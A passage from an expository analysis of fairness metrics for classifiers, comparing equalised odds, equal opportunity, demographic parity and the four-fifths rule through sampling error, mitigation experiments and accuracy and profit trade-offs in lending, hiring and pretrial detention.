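The equalised odds ratio has the same problem. With repayment as the positive label, the lender's ratio is 0.75, from FPRs of 20% and 15%. If the lender codes default as the positive label and refusal as the positive decision, the TPRs become 80% and 85% and the FPRs 20% and 22.5%. The ratio rises to 0.89, above 0.8, although no applicant's decision has changed. The usual equalised odds gap is 0.05 under both codings. This is a practical argument for using differences and against Yeh and colleagues' recommendation.

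Equal opportunity is especially sensitive to the choice between true positive rates (TPRs) and miss rates when models are accurate. TPRs of 99% and 98% have a ratio of 0.99, but the corresponding miss rates of 1% and 2% have a ratio of 0.5. Yeh and colleagues used miss rates in their experiments, so the equal opportunity disparities they found would probably have looked smaller with TPRs.

### Ways to summarise equalised odds

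Software packages combine the TPR and FPR gaps in different ways. Fairlearn can report either the larger gap or the average of the two absolute gaps. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduces a toolkit that offers an "average odds difference", which averages the signed gaps, and an "equal opportunity difference", which is the TPR gap alone. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, which documents another toolkit, also defines "average odds" with signs, but subtracts the groups in opposite orders for the TPR and the FPR.

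The table shows these summaries for four models, in percentage points. The first two columns give the first group's rate minus the second's, and the other columns give sizes without a sign. The last model is invented. Its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 10% in one group, compared with 70% and 30% in the other.

| Model | TPR gap | FPR gap | Larger gap | Average without signs | AI Fairness 360 average | Fidelity average |
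|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Simulation with one threshold | 24.4 | 17.4 | 24.4 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 3.5 |
| Mortgage bank, TPR of 70% and 30% of each group selected | 0 | −15.6 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Less accurate for the second group | 20 | −20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

With a tolerance of 10 points, only the lender's model passes on the larger gap, but each of the other three passes on at least one other summary. The AI Fairness 360 average is zero for the last model because the second group's higher false positive rate offsets its lower true positive rate. A bank using such a model would wrongly refuse 30% of the second group's good borrowers and 10% of the first's, even though the average would indicate perfect fairness.

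Fidelity's version detects that case but misses the opposite one, in which one group has both the higher TPR and the higher FPR. A single threshold usually produces this pattern when base rates differ, so the formula does not detect the most predictable violation of equalised odds. Two toolkits can therefore report very different "average odds" for the same model.

Fairlearn's developers discussed cancellation when they added their own average, in a public thread titled *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*. One noted that AI Fairness 360 lets gaps "cancel out", and they chose to average absolute values instead. Another maintainer preferred reporting the two error rates separately, because even an average of absolute values can make a large gap look moderate, as in the mortgage bank's result of 7.8 points. The TPR gap alone does not show the bank's problem at all,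 although that is the correct result for an auditor who cares only about equal opportunity.

### Sampling error

Every rate in an audit is an estimate from a limited number of people. Checking equalised odds takes more data than comparing selection rates, because the auditor must also split each group by label. The lender can compare selection rates using 200 applicants in each group, but it can estimate the FPR from only the 80 people in group A and 120 in group B who would default.

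The large-sample method in Ferrara and colleagues shows what this costs. If r is a group's rate and n the number of people it is based on, the standard error of the gap is:

√[r(1 − r)/n for group A + r(1 − r)/n for group B]

For the FPRs, the two terms are 0.20 × 0.80/80 = 0.0020 and 0.15 × 0.85/120 = 0.0011. The square root of their sum is the standard error, 0.055. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the FPR gap is 5 points, plus or minus 11.

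| Gap | People in groups A and B | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 200 and 200 | 16 points | 6 to 26 |
| TPR | 120 and 80 | 2.5 points | −9 to 14 |
| FPR | 80 and 120 | 5 points | −6 to 16 |

The lender's equalised odds gap of 5 points passes a 10-point tolerance, but the data are also compatible with a true gap well above 10 points. Its disparate impact ratio is also uncertain, with a standard interval from 0.58 to 0.88 that includes the 0.8 cut-off.

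Taking the larger of two noisy gaps also tends to exaggerate the result, so equalised odds can look harder to satisfy in small samples than it is. Suppose the lender's true TPR were 80% and its true FPR 20% in both groups, so the true equalised odds gap was zero. By an original calculation, samples of this size would still show an average gap of about 6.5 points, and about 16% of them would show a gap above 10 points. If the lender's true approval rate were 50% in both groups, only about 5% of samples would show a selection-rate difference above 10 points.

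Rare labels make the problem worse. Only 11.2% of women in the Adult training data are high earners, so a random sample of 1,000 such women would contain about 112. If a model correctly identified 60% of them, the margin of error on its TPR for women would be about 9 points. The margin of error on a selection rate of 8% among the same 1,000 women would be less than 2 points.

Ferrara and colleagues observed wider intervals for equal opportunity than for selection rates on both Adult and COMPAS. They split each data set at random 20 times, retrained the model each time and applied a fixed 0.1 cut-off to differences in selection rates. For one small group in COMPAS, about half the splits showed a violation. Narla likewise found that setting a minimum group size could reverse some apparent results.

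The formula fails in very small groups. For a group of two people in the Adult dataset, it gave an interval only about one point wide, from −20.4 to −19.2 points. This happens because a selection rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes that group's term in the formula zero. A Bayesian method, which starts from a broad range of possible rates and updates it with the data, gave −19 to 49 points. Ferrara and colleagues switch to that method when any count of selected or rejected people is below 30.

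Their test checks whether the gap could be zero, so in a large enough data set it will flag differences too small to matter. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, instead test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance, which they say should depend on the legal, ethical or practical context. The two tests can give different results. The lender's 16-point gap in selection rates is clearly above zero, but a simple one-sided version of the second test gives a lower bound of about 8 points, so the data do not establish that the gap exceeds a tolerance of 10 points. Tang and colleagues would accept that result when a false accusation is the more serious mistake. For early warning, where missing a real disparity is worse, they propose more sensitive tests that raise more false alarms near the tolerance.

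## What mitigation experiments found

Mitigation experiments can test two versions of the claim that equalised odds is easier to satisfy: that equalised odds gaps start out smaller than gaps in selection rates, and that mitigation narrows them more. Narla tested one mitigation method on an unusually wide range of prediction tasks, covering reoffending (COMPAS), income (Folktables, a newer replacement for Adult), bar exam results (twice), consumer loans, loans to agricultural businesses, use of health care (MEPS) and school maths results.

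### One method on eight tasks

For each of eight tasks, Narla trained a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted inputs, and random forest and gradient boosting models, which both combine many decision trees. Narla applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer to all three models on five tasks and to only two on the other three, giving 21 combinations of task and model. Without changing the trained model, this method sets a separate decision threshold for each group to predict as well as possible while meeting a fairness constraint. It sometimes picks between two thresholds at random to meet the constraint exactly.

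The tool ran once with a constraint on selection rates and once with a constraint on error rates. The two "after" columns below therefore describe different sets of decisions, each from the run that targeted that column's metric.

| Task and model | Demographic parity difference before | After | Equalised odds gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 | 0.714 | 0.701 | 0.654 |
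| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 | 0.714 | 0.686 | 0.731 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 0.857 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| Folktables, logistic regression | 0.301 | 0.348 | 0.728 | 0.314 |
| Folktables, random forest | 0.290 | 0.193 | 0.732 | 0.836 |
| Folktables, gradient boosting | 0.302 | 0.373 | 0.767 | 0.417 |
| Law School, logistic regression | 0.329 | 0.011 | 0.543 | 0.060 |
| Law School, gradient boosting | 0.351 | 0.030 | 0.528 | 0.007 |
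| Law School (second run), logistic regression | 0.329 | 0.010 | 0.543 | 0.061 |
| Law School (second run), random forest | 0.336 | 0.012 | 0.524 | 0.472 |
| Law School (second run), gradient boosting | 0.342 | 0.014 | 0.518 | 0.016 |
| Consumer loans, logistic regression | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| Consumer loans, gradient boosting | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| Agricultural loans, logistic regression | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.047 |
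| Agricultural loans, gradient boosting | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.177 |
| Health care, logistic regression | 0.069 | 0.013 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| Health care, random forest | 0.089 | 0.253 | 0.053 | 0.071 |
| Health care, gradient boosting | 0.092 | 0.013 | 0.056 | 0.039 |
| School maths, logistic regression | 0.212 | 0.010 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| School maths, random forest | 0.235 | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.180 |
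| School maths, gradient boosting | 0.237 | 0.215 | 0.314 | 0.114 |

Before mitigation, the equalised odds gap was larger than the demographic parity difference in 16 of the 21 combinations, smaller in four and equal in one. Seven combinations had an equalised odds gap below 0.1, and the same seven had a demographic parity difference below 0.1. After mitigation, ten combinations had an equalised odds gap below 0.1, and 12 had a demographic parity difference below 0.1.

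The equalised odds gap shrank in 15 combinations and the demographic parity difference in 12. Relative to their starting values, the equalised odds gap had the better result in 11 combinations and the demographic parity difference in 10.

### Tiny groups, repeated data and misplaced thresholds

Many of the largest numbers in the table are based on very few people. The COMPAS test data include seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant out of 1,235. Both metrics compare the groups with the highest and lowest rates, however small those groups are, and a rate based on one person can only be 0% or 100%. Narla found that either the Asian or the Native American group had the highest or lowest rate in every COMPAS result.

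Removing very small groups changes which gap is larger. For gradient boosting on COMPAS, the equalised odds gap before mitigation falls from 1.000 to 0.296 and the demographic parity difference falls from 0.857 to 0.361, so the equalised odds gap becomes the smaller of the two. Folktables also has very small groups, with one of five people and another of 25 among 20,000. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30, the constraint on selection rates narrowed the demographic parity difference in all six COMPAS and Folktables models. In the table, which includes the small groups, the same constraint widens the difference in four of the six.

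The two Law School evaluations use the same 18,692 records, so five of the 21 combinations come from one data set. Excluding COMPAS, Folktables and the first Law School run leaves 13 combinations. The equalised odds gap was larger before mitigation in eight of these, and the demographic parity difference had the better proportional result in eight, so equalised odds had no advantage on either measure in this subset.

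Another problem is that Narla chose the thresholds using the records that had trained the models, and a random forest almost memorises its training records. On the school data, the forest classified every training record correctly. Its scores for new students were less clear-cut, so the thresholds no longer fitted. With thresholds chosen on records kept out of training, the forest's demographic parity difference on the school data fell from 0.235 to 0.007 instead of rising to 0.363. On the health data, it fell from 0.086 to 0.037 instead of rising to 0.253. The same flaw may explain why the equalised odds gap for the Law School random forest barely moved, but the published check covers only the constraint on selection rates.

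Mitigation also changed the objective. The original models used their default threshold, while ThresholdOptimizer maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among people with positive labels and among people with negative labels. On consumer loans, gradient boosting went from predicting default for under 4% of borrowers to predicting it for about 40% in every income group, although only 20% defaulted. The experiments had no version that changed the objective but not the fairness constraint, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

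The consumer loan results also show that differences in rates can understate a disparity when few people get the positive prediction. Before mitigation, both gaps were below 0.1, but the model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter.

### When equalising error rates also raises the disparate impact ratio

On Folktables, Narla compared each racial group of at least 30 people with white respondents, using the gradient boosting model. The constraint on error rates brought several groups above the four-fifths threshold, although it did not target selection rates.

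| Group | Disparate impact ratio before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Multiracial | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| American Indian (214 people) | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Pacific Islander (33 people) | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| Other | 0.42 | Just under 0.80 |

A model with equal error rates can pass the four-fifths rule if it makes enough false positives relative to true positives, and this model was right only about three quarters of the time before mitigation. The switch to balanced accuracy may also have raised the ratios by raising overall selection rates. Better information about respondents' incomes could therefore lower some of these ratios, even if error rates stayed equal. The result for Pacific Islanders is especially uncertain because, in a group of 33, one more positive prediction adds three percentage points to the selection rate.

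### Seventeen mitigation methods

In an earlier study, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied 17 methods to seven kinds of model on eight tasks drawn from five data sets. One method did not work on every task, which left 938 combinations of method, model and task. They repeated each combination 50 times with a new split of the data. The table shows how often each gap shrank by a statistically significant amount.

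| Metric | Share of applications with a significant improvement |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 59% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 52% |
| Average of the TPR and FPR gaps | 50% |
| Difference in overall error rate | 24% |

The weak result in the last row is poor evidence about equalised odds, because the overall error rate, which is the share of all decisions in a group that are wrong, depends on the group's base rate. A lender that approves everyone satisfies equalised odds, but if 40% of group A and 60% of group B would default, its error rates are 40% and 60%. Chen and colleagues found that methods that reduced the difference in overall error rate between groups often made the other three metrics worse.

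The first three rows suggest that selection-rate gaps are slightly easier to improve. That some methods were designed for selection rates is at most part of the reason, since six of the 17 targeted error rates in some form. Three of those six also tried to keep scores calibrated, which conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. One of these three improved fairness in only 23% of cases, the lowest share of any method. The method that targets only equalised odds did much better, with the second-best average rank for the TPR and FPR gaps.

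The percentages count improvements but don't measure their size. They may also understate progress on error rates, because error rate estimates are noisier and an improvement of the same size is less likely to be statistically significant. Chen and colleagues did not measure the disparate impact ratio because it compares the same selection rates as the demographic parity difference.

The metrics usually improved or worsened together. Changes in the demographic parity difference and in the average error-rate gap had a correlation of 0.87, and the relationship was positive and significant in 55 of 56 combinations of task and model. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) offers an explanation. In its tests of eight methods on tabular data, mitigation tended to lower the advantaged group's selection rate, TPR and FPR and raise the disadvantaged group's. A single threshold usually gives the advantaged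 group higher values on all three, and in that case these changes narrow every gap.

### Experiments that favour the claim

Other experiments report both metrics on the same decisions, so they can show whether a repair aimed at one metric also improves the other. *BiasGuard* (Cohen-Inger, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that aims to reduce the equalised odds gap without retraining the model. The method checks whether the model's prediction for a person would change if their recorded sex, race or age group did. If so, it generates artificial records of similar people from the other group and averages the predictions for them with the original one.

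They compared it with ThresholdOptimizer on five data sets, using random forests. Their equalised odds figure averages the TPR and FPR gaps, but they also publish each gap, so the table uses the larger one. The table also inverts ratios above 1, so that 1 is always the best score.

| Data and groups | Equalised odds gap: original | ThresholdOptimizer | BiasGuard | Disparate impact ratio: original | ThresholdOptimizer | BiasGuard |
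|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School, sex | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Surgery, age | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Recruitment, sex | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Adult, race | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The original model for Adult clearly illustrates the claim, with a small equalised odds gap and a very low disparate impact ratio. The surgery and recruitment models have the opposite pattern. After BiasGuard, all five models have an equalised odds gap below 0.1 (two of them only just), but only three pass the four-fifths rule. After ThresholdOptimizer, all five pass the four-fifths rule, but only two have an equalised odds gap below 0.1. The near-equal selection rates suggest that the researchers set ThresholdOptimizer to equalise them.

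On the recruitment data, BiasGuard raises the published ratio of selection rates from 1.11 to 1.47, so the rates move further apart. This is easy to miss because the original table marks a higher ratio as better. Some of the ratios are also unstable. For the Adult data, the original ratio averages 1.92 with a reported spread of 0.59, so the exact size of the improvement is doubtful.

*A Multi-Stage Framework for Bias Detection and Mitigation in AI-Driven Recruitment Systems* (Assafuah, Turner and colleagues, 2026) also uses Adult, this time to compare men and women. Despite the title, the data contain no hiring decisions, so the experiment treats people who earned more than $50,000 as if an employer had selected them. The table compares three repairs by each model's disparate impact ratio and equal opportunity gap.

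| Repair | Logistic regression: ratio | Gap | Random forest: ratio | Gap | Neural network: ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.378 | 0.20 | 0.355 | 0.20 | 0.362 |
| Reweighing | 0.73 | 0.021 | 0.45 | 0.178 | 0.65 | 0.006 |
| ThresholdOptimizer, for equal selection | 0.96 | 0.152 | 0.98 | 0.084 | 0.95 | 0.189 |
| The authors' three-stage method | 0.81 | 0.044 | 0.80 | 0.071 | 0.86 | 0.084 |

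Reweighing produces the pattern the claim predicts. It weights the training records to remove the statistical link between group and label. In these data, 24.8% of everyone and 11.4% of women are high earners, so each high-earning woman gets a weight of 24.8/11.4, or about 2.2. Two of the three models then have almost no equal opportunity gap, but all three fail the four-fifths rule. ThresholdOptimizer does the reverse. For logistic regression, the ratio and the difference together imply that it selects roughly 16% of each sex. Since 31% of men are high earners, it must miss about half of them even if every man it selects is a high earner.

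The paper's tables imply that the three-stage method reduced the demographic parity difference by 81% to 88% and the equal opportunity gap by 77% to 88%. For logistic regression, the equal opportunity gap fell further. The abstract gives reductions of 70% to 85% and 47% to 75% respectively, which would mean that selection rates were clearly easier to equalise. The "before" figures come from one random split of the data, while the method's tests used five, which may explain some of the mismatch.

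The method's objective also favours the disparate impact ratio. It minimises the equal opportunity gap, plus half the demographic parity difference, plus five times any shortfall of the ratio below 0.8. For the original logistic regression, those three terms would be 0.38, 0.14 and 3.05, so the search can initially reduce the total most by raising the ratio. Once the ratio reaches 0.8, the last term disappears, and two of the three models finish at 0.80 and 0.81. Assafuah and colleagues therefore show that a team can reach the four-fifths threshold by optimising for it, but their experiment cannot show that selection rates are naturally easier to equalise. It also leaves out the FPR, so it does not test equalised odds in full.

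### Recidivism and health care

Whether a model is found to violate equalised odds can depend more on the test than on the size of the gap. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models on US National Institute of Justice data and compared predictions for Black and white people. The positive prediction was the favourable one, that a person would not reoffend.

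| Model | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65.6% | 0.023 | 0.042 | −0.001 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 71.5% | 0.049 | 0.071 | 0.018 |
| Random forest | 72.2% | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0.029 |
| Gradient boosting | 73.7% | 0.047 | 0.054 | 0.022 |

All four models violated both equalised odds and parity in selection rates, and the equalised odds gap was larger every time. But Joshi counted any statistically significant gap as a violation, and split the data into 250 parts to estimate each gap. With that much data, even a false positive rate gap of 0.018 was highly significant. With a tolerance of 0.1, every model would pass on both metrics. Joshi did not try any mitigation, so the study is evidence only about the size of gaps before mitigation.

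A model may also look fair because it has learned little. *FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) tested 12 mitigation methods on seven health data sets with 11 fairness metrics, including statistical parity (equal selection rates) and equalised odds. On one large diabetes data set, models satisfied between nine and all 11 of the metrics, measured as ratios, before any mitigation. The researchers suggest that balanced data can produce fair results without mitigation. But the models were right only 54% to 62% of the time, and predicting the more common outcome for everyone would have been right 57% of the time.

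Criscuolo and colleagues found few statistically significant differences between mitigation methods. They rank the methods on each metric but don't compare how much the gaps on different metrics narrowed. Their pass rates depend on an unusual cut-off. They convert each ratio to (ratio − 1)/(ratio + 1) and count any result within 0.15 of zero as a pass, which allows a disparate impact ratio as low as 0.74.

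### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement about starting gaps comes from differences in how well the models separate the two labels. Joshi's models separated them poorly, and their selection-rate gaps fell between their TPR and FPR gaps, as happens when base rates contribute little. In Narla's health-care task, by contrast, the equalised odds gap started smaller for all three models, as the claim predicts.

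When one label is rare, accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a model separates the labels. Narla's logistic regression for the second Law School run was 91% accurate, yet its equalised odds gap was 0.54. Most students in the data pass the bar, so a model can be accurate while doing badly on the few who fail. The false positive rate is calculated only from those few students, so a large gap in it between groups barely affects overall selection rates.

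Which gap is larger before mitigation can also vary between models trained on the same data. For the original logistic regression in Assafuah and colleagues, men's and women's selection rates differed by 29 percentage points. The published rates imply that differing base rates account for only about 8 of those points and unequal error rates for the other 21. The TPR gap is larger than the selection-rate gap. Rivas and Frank's logistic regression, also trained on Adult, had a selection-rate gap of 19 points and an equalised odds gap of about 12. The two teams used different inputs and thresholds.

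Which criterion looks easier to satisfy after mitigation depends mostly on the metric the method targets. When base rates differ, closing one gap in a useful model eventually leaves the other in place or opens it. BiasGuard and reweighing made equalised odds or equal opportunity look easier, while thresholds set for equal selection made the four-fifths rule look easier. A comparison that uses only one of these methods therefore mostly reflects that method's target.

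Separate thresholds for each group make either target much easier to reach. A team can then change one group's selection rate alone, whereas lowering a shared threshold to select more of the disadvantaged group also selects more of the other group. Equalising selection rates requires matching only one rate between groups, and the team can do this without knowing anyone's label. Equalised odds requires matching two rates, both estimated from labelled data, which leaves more room for error when the team applies the thresholds to new people. This may be why the constraint on selection rates left more models below 0.1 in Narla's results.

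### From benchmarks to deployed systems

Benchmarks usually include a label for every person, but deployed systems often score people who have no label. The consumer loan data record whether borrowers repaid, so they contain only people who received a loan. A lender would use its model on all applicants, including those earlier lenders would have refused. The benchmark's selection rates and error rates may not hold for that wider group.

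A deployed system's applicants also change over time. Narla simulated this by moving each repaired model's demographic parity difference 60% of the way back to its original value. A monitor then flagged the five Law School models, which had met the 0.1 tolerance after mitigation. But Narla chose the size of the shift, so the test shows only that the monitor can detect a shift that large. How often repaired models move back towards their original disparity in real use is unknown.

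Benchmarks also treat the prediction as the final decision. In practice, a loan officer may overrule the model, and a refused applicant may change something and apply again. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) examines reapplication on credit data, comparing how much people in different groups would have to change to get a loan. One of three measures of that disparity differed significantly across the original models and three mitigation methods. A lender that wants refused applicants in each group to have a similar chance of qualifying later would have to measure that separately.

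## What each metric costs in accuracy and profit

One metric may be easier to satisfy than another in the sense that a decision-maker gives up less accuracy, profit or safety to meet it. The best-known figures come from Hardt and colleagues, who estimated how much a lender would earn from lending based on credit scores under different fairness rules. Equalised odds kept more of the profit than equal selection rates did, but equal opportunity, a looser condition that ignores false positives, kept the most of the three.

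### Profit from credit scores

The data are 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. A person counts as a defaulter if they failed to pay a debt on any account for at least 90 days during the next 18 to 24 months. The imagined lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a bad loan loses about 4.6 times as much as a good loan earns.

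| Rule | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | In each group, the score at which 82% of people do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% of people overall do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One score per group, so that the same share of non-defaulters qualifies | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two scores per group, so that the same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
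| Demographic parity | One score per group, so that the same share of all its members qualifies | 69.8% |

Demographic parity reduces profit by 30.2% from its maximum, equalised odds by 19.8%, and equal opportunity by 7.2%.

Equalised odds needs two score thresholds per group because the credit score predicts default better for some groups than for others. Raising a single threshold lowers a group's TPR and FPR together, and the pairs of rates it can produce differ between groups. Equalised odds requires the same pair in every group, so single thresholds fail if the groups have no useful pair in common. The lender can still reach a less accurate pair if everyone above the higher threshold qualifies, nobody below the lower one does, and people in between qualify at random. This random selection makes decisions about well-predicted groups less accurate, to match those about the group that the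 score predicts worst. Equal opportunity requires only one matching rate, which is possible with a single threshold per group, so the lender can keep using its more accurate predictions for white applicants.

Hardt and colleagues regard this cost as a useful incentive. Without a fairness rule, creditworthy people are refused loans because the lender predicts poorly for their group. Under equal opportunity or equalised odds, those poor predictions reduce the lender's profit instead, and it can reduce the loss by collecting better data.

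### How the break-even rate changes the ranking

The percentages in the table are illustrative. An 18% chance of default on any account corresponds to only about a 2% chance of default on a new loan. The researchers chose the broader definition of default because it shows the difference between equalised odds and equal opportunity more clearly. The percentages in the table also change with the break-even rate. If even very risky loans were profitable, the lender would approve everyone and none of the rules would cost anything.

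The next table shows how much the break-even rate can matter for the lender's model from the worked example. The calculation is original and again repairs the model by reversing some decisions at random, in whichever way costs least. A bad loan loses as much as a good one earns at a break-even rate of 50%, and three times as much at 75%.

| Rule | Profit kept at a 50% break-even rate | Profit kept at a 75% break-even rate |
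|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 98% | 97% |
| Equalised odds | 95% | 70% |
| Four-fifths rule | 95% | 91% |
| Demographic parity | 82% | 76% |

When a bad loan costs three times as much, equalised odds goes from much cheaper than demographic parity to the most expensive rule, because the lender has to make five or six more bad loans in group B to equalise the false positive rates. The lender can meet either selection-rate rule by refusing more people in group A instead, which is cheap when good loans earn little but doesn't help anyone in group B. Equal opportunity is the cheapest rule in both columns.

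Meeting the four-fifths rule also reduces accuracy and profit far less than meeting demographic parity does. Hardt and colleagues tested demographic parity only in its exact form, so their figures overstate what a lender would lose by aiming for a disparate impact ratio of 0.8.

Approximate versions of other rules may also cost lenders little. In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) compared eight mitigation methods on seven credit data sets of 1,000 to 307,511 applicants each, measuring both profit and accuracy. They compared age groups and found that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level "at a relatively low cost". Methods that act during training balanced profit and fairness well, and a model could approximately satisfy several fairness criteria at once.

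Kozodoi and colleagues recommend equalised odds for credit scoring, partly because it accounts for both kinds of mistake. But their formula averages the signed TPR and FPR gaps, as in AI Fairness 360, so the two can cancel out. Their finding that equalised odds costs little is therefore weaker evidence when the metric is defined as the larger of the two gaps.

### The minimum error under equal selection rates

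Demographic parity has a cost that no improvement in prediction can remove. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that any classifier with equal selection rates satisfies:

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ base-rate gap

If 60% of group A would repay a loan and the lender approves 50%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group, because each mistake changes the number of approvals by only one. If 40% of group B would repay, approving 50% of that group also means being wrong about at least 10% of it. Approving 60% of both groups would lower the minimum to zero for group A but raise it to 20% for group B. At any shared approval rate, the two minimums add up to at least 20 percentage points.

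If selection rates are only roughly equal, the minimum is the base-rate gap minus the demographic parity difference. Equalised odds has no such minimum, because a perfect predictor satisfies it. With an imperfect predictor, satisfying it can still reduce profit substantially, as the credit-score figures show.

The bound does not mean that every model must lose accuracy to reach parity. Zhao and Gordon trained neural networks on Adult, where men's and women's error rates must add up to at least 19.7 points under parity. Their ordinary network's error rates already added up to 27.5 points. They then added a second network to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal representation, and trained the first network to prevent this. The table shows the results as they gave this goal more weight.

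| Weight on hiding sex | Demographic parity difference | Overall error rate | Sum of the two groups' error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 15.7% | 27.5 points |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 15.9% | 27.8 points |
| 1 | 0.113 | 16.2% | 28.6 points |
| 5 | 0.032 | 16.6% | 29.5 points |
| 50 | 0.028 | 20.1% | 36.0 points |

A weight of 5 cut the gap by 83% and raised the overall error rate by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight to 50 barely narrowed the gap further but added another 3.5 points of error. Predicting a low income for everyone would give exact parity with an error rate of about 24.6%, so the network with a weight of 50 had lost half of the original network's advantage over that baseline. The theorem does not require this loss, so some of it may come from a training method that works badly at high weights.

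### Repairing a perfect predictor

The minimum matters most when a model is very accurate. In the mortgage example, a perfect predictor selects the 2,000 of 6,000 established workers who would repay and the 200 of 2,000 young workers who would. It satisfies equalised odds without repair, but its disparate impact ratio is 0.30. The table, also an original calculation, shows the mistakes the bank would have to introduce to raise the ratio.

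| Target | If the bank selects more young workers | If the bank selects fewer established workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | No mistakes | No mistakes |
| Disparate impact ratio of 0.8 | About 333 false approvals | 1,250 false refusals |
| Disparate impact ratio of 1 | About 467 false approvals | 1,400 false refusals |

The bank can reach a selection-rate ratio of 0.8 by raising the rate for young workers from 10% to 26.7%, or about 533 people, but all 333 of the additional people would fail to repay. It can instead cut the rate for established workers from 33.3% to 12.5%, or 750 people, which means turning away 1,250 who would repay. Both changes cause the minimum number of mistakes possible under Zhao and Gordon's bound for the remaining gap, but the second causes almost four times as many because the group of established workers is larger.

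The first repair makes fewer mistakes, but it can still cost more. If the bank lent to everyone it selected, 333 bad loans would cost more than 1,250 missed good ones once a bad loan lost more than 3.75 times what a good one earned, which corresponds to a break-even rate of about 79%. At the 82% rate in the credit-score study, a bank that cared only about profit would turn away the 1,250 good borrowers. But the bank in this example only selects applications for closer examination, so a false approval may take up only staff time.

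*Non-Discriminatory Machine Learning through Convex Fairness Criteria* (Goel, Yaghini and Faltings, 2018) proves a condition equivalent to the one derived earlier for when an imperfect model with equal error rates passes the four-fifths rule. The paper concludes that when the ratio of the base rates is below 0.8, such a model must give up some accuracy to pass, although it can still be useful.

### Training with a minimum disparate impact ratio

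How much the four-fifths rule reduces accuracy in practice depends on how far the base rates are from satisfying it. A perfect predictor's ratio is 0.78 on Law School and 0.36 on Adult, so the floor of 0.8 that Khatti and colleagues imposed during training requires very little change on Law School and a great deal on Adult.

| Data set | Accuracy with a floor of 0.8 | Accuracy with a floor of 0.9 | Accuracy of predicting the commoner label for everyone |
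|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 90.1% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| Adult | 81.4% | 80.8% | 75.6% |

The same network reached 84.6% accuracy on Adult under a different fairness constraint that set no floor on the ratio. The floor of 0.8 therefore lowered accuracy by at least three percentage points, more than a third of the network's advantage over predicting a low income for everyone. Raising the floor from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered accuracy by only another 0.6 points.

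Accuracy is a poor measure of how much a constraint worsens predictions on the Law School dataset, because most students pass the bar exam. With the floor at 0.8, the model was right about 92.4% of students in the larger racial group, but predicting that all of them would pass would have been right about 92.3%. With so small an advantage over that prediction, the model had little accuracy to lose to a constraint. A law school that wanted to find the few students who needed help would care more about how many of them the model missed.

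### The cost to public safety

In pretrial detention decisions, the advantage of equalising error rates looks much smaller. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants and prevented as much violent crime as possible under that rule's constraint. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

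| Constraint | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The increases are relative to a rule that detains the riskiest 30% regardless of race. "Low-risk" detainees are people whom that rule would have released. Because the number of detainees is fixed, each of them takes the place of someone riskier.

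Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates as well as equal false positive rates. The extra requirement leaves fewer rules to choose from, so on these estimates full equalised odds would increase violent crime by at least the 7% found for equal false positive rates alone. That increase could be at most two percentage points smaller than the increase under equal detention rates, and it might be larger. The risk model was only moderately good at ranking defendants, and equalised odds loses much of its advantage when prediction is weak.

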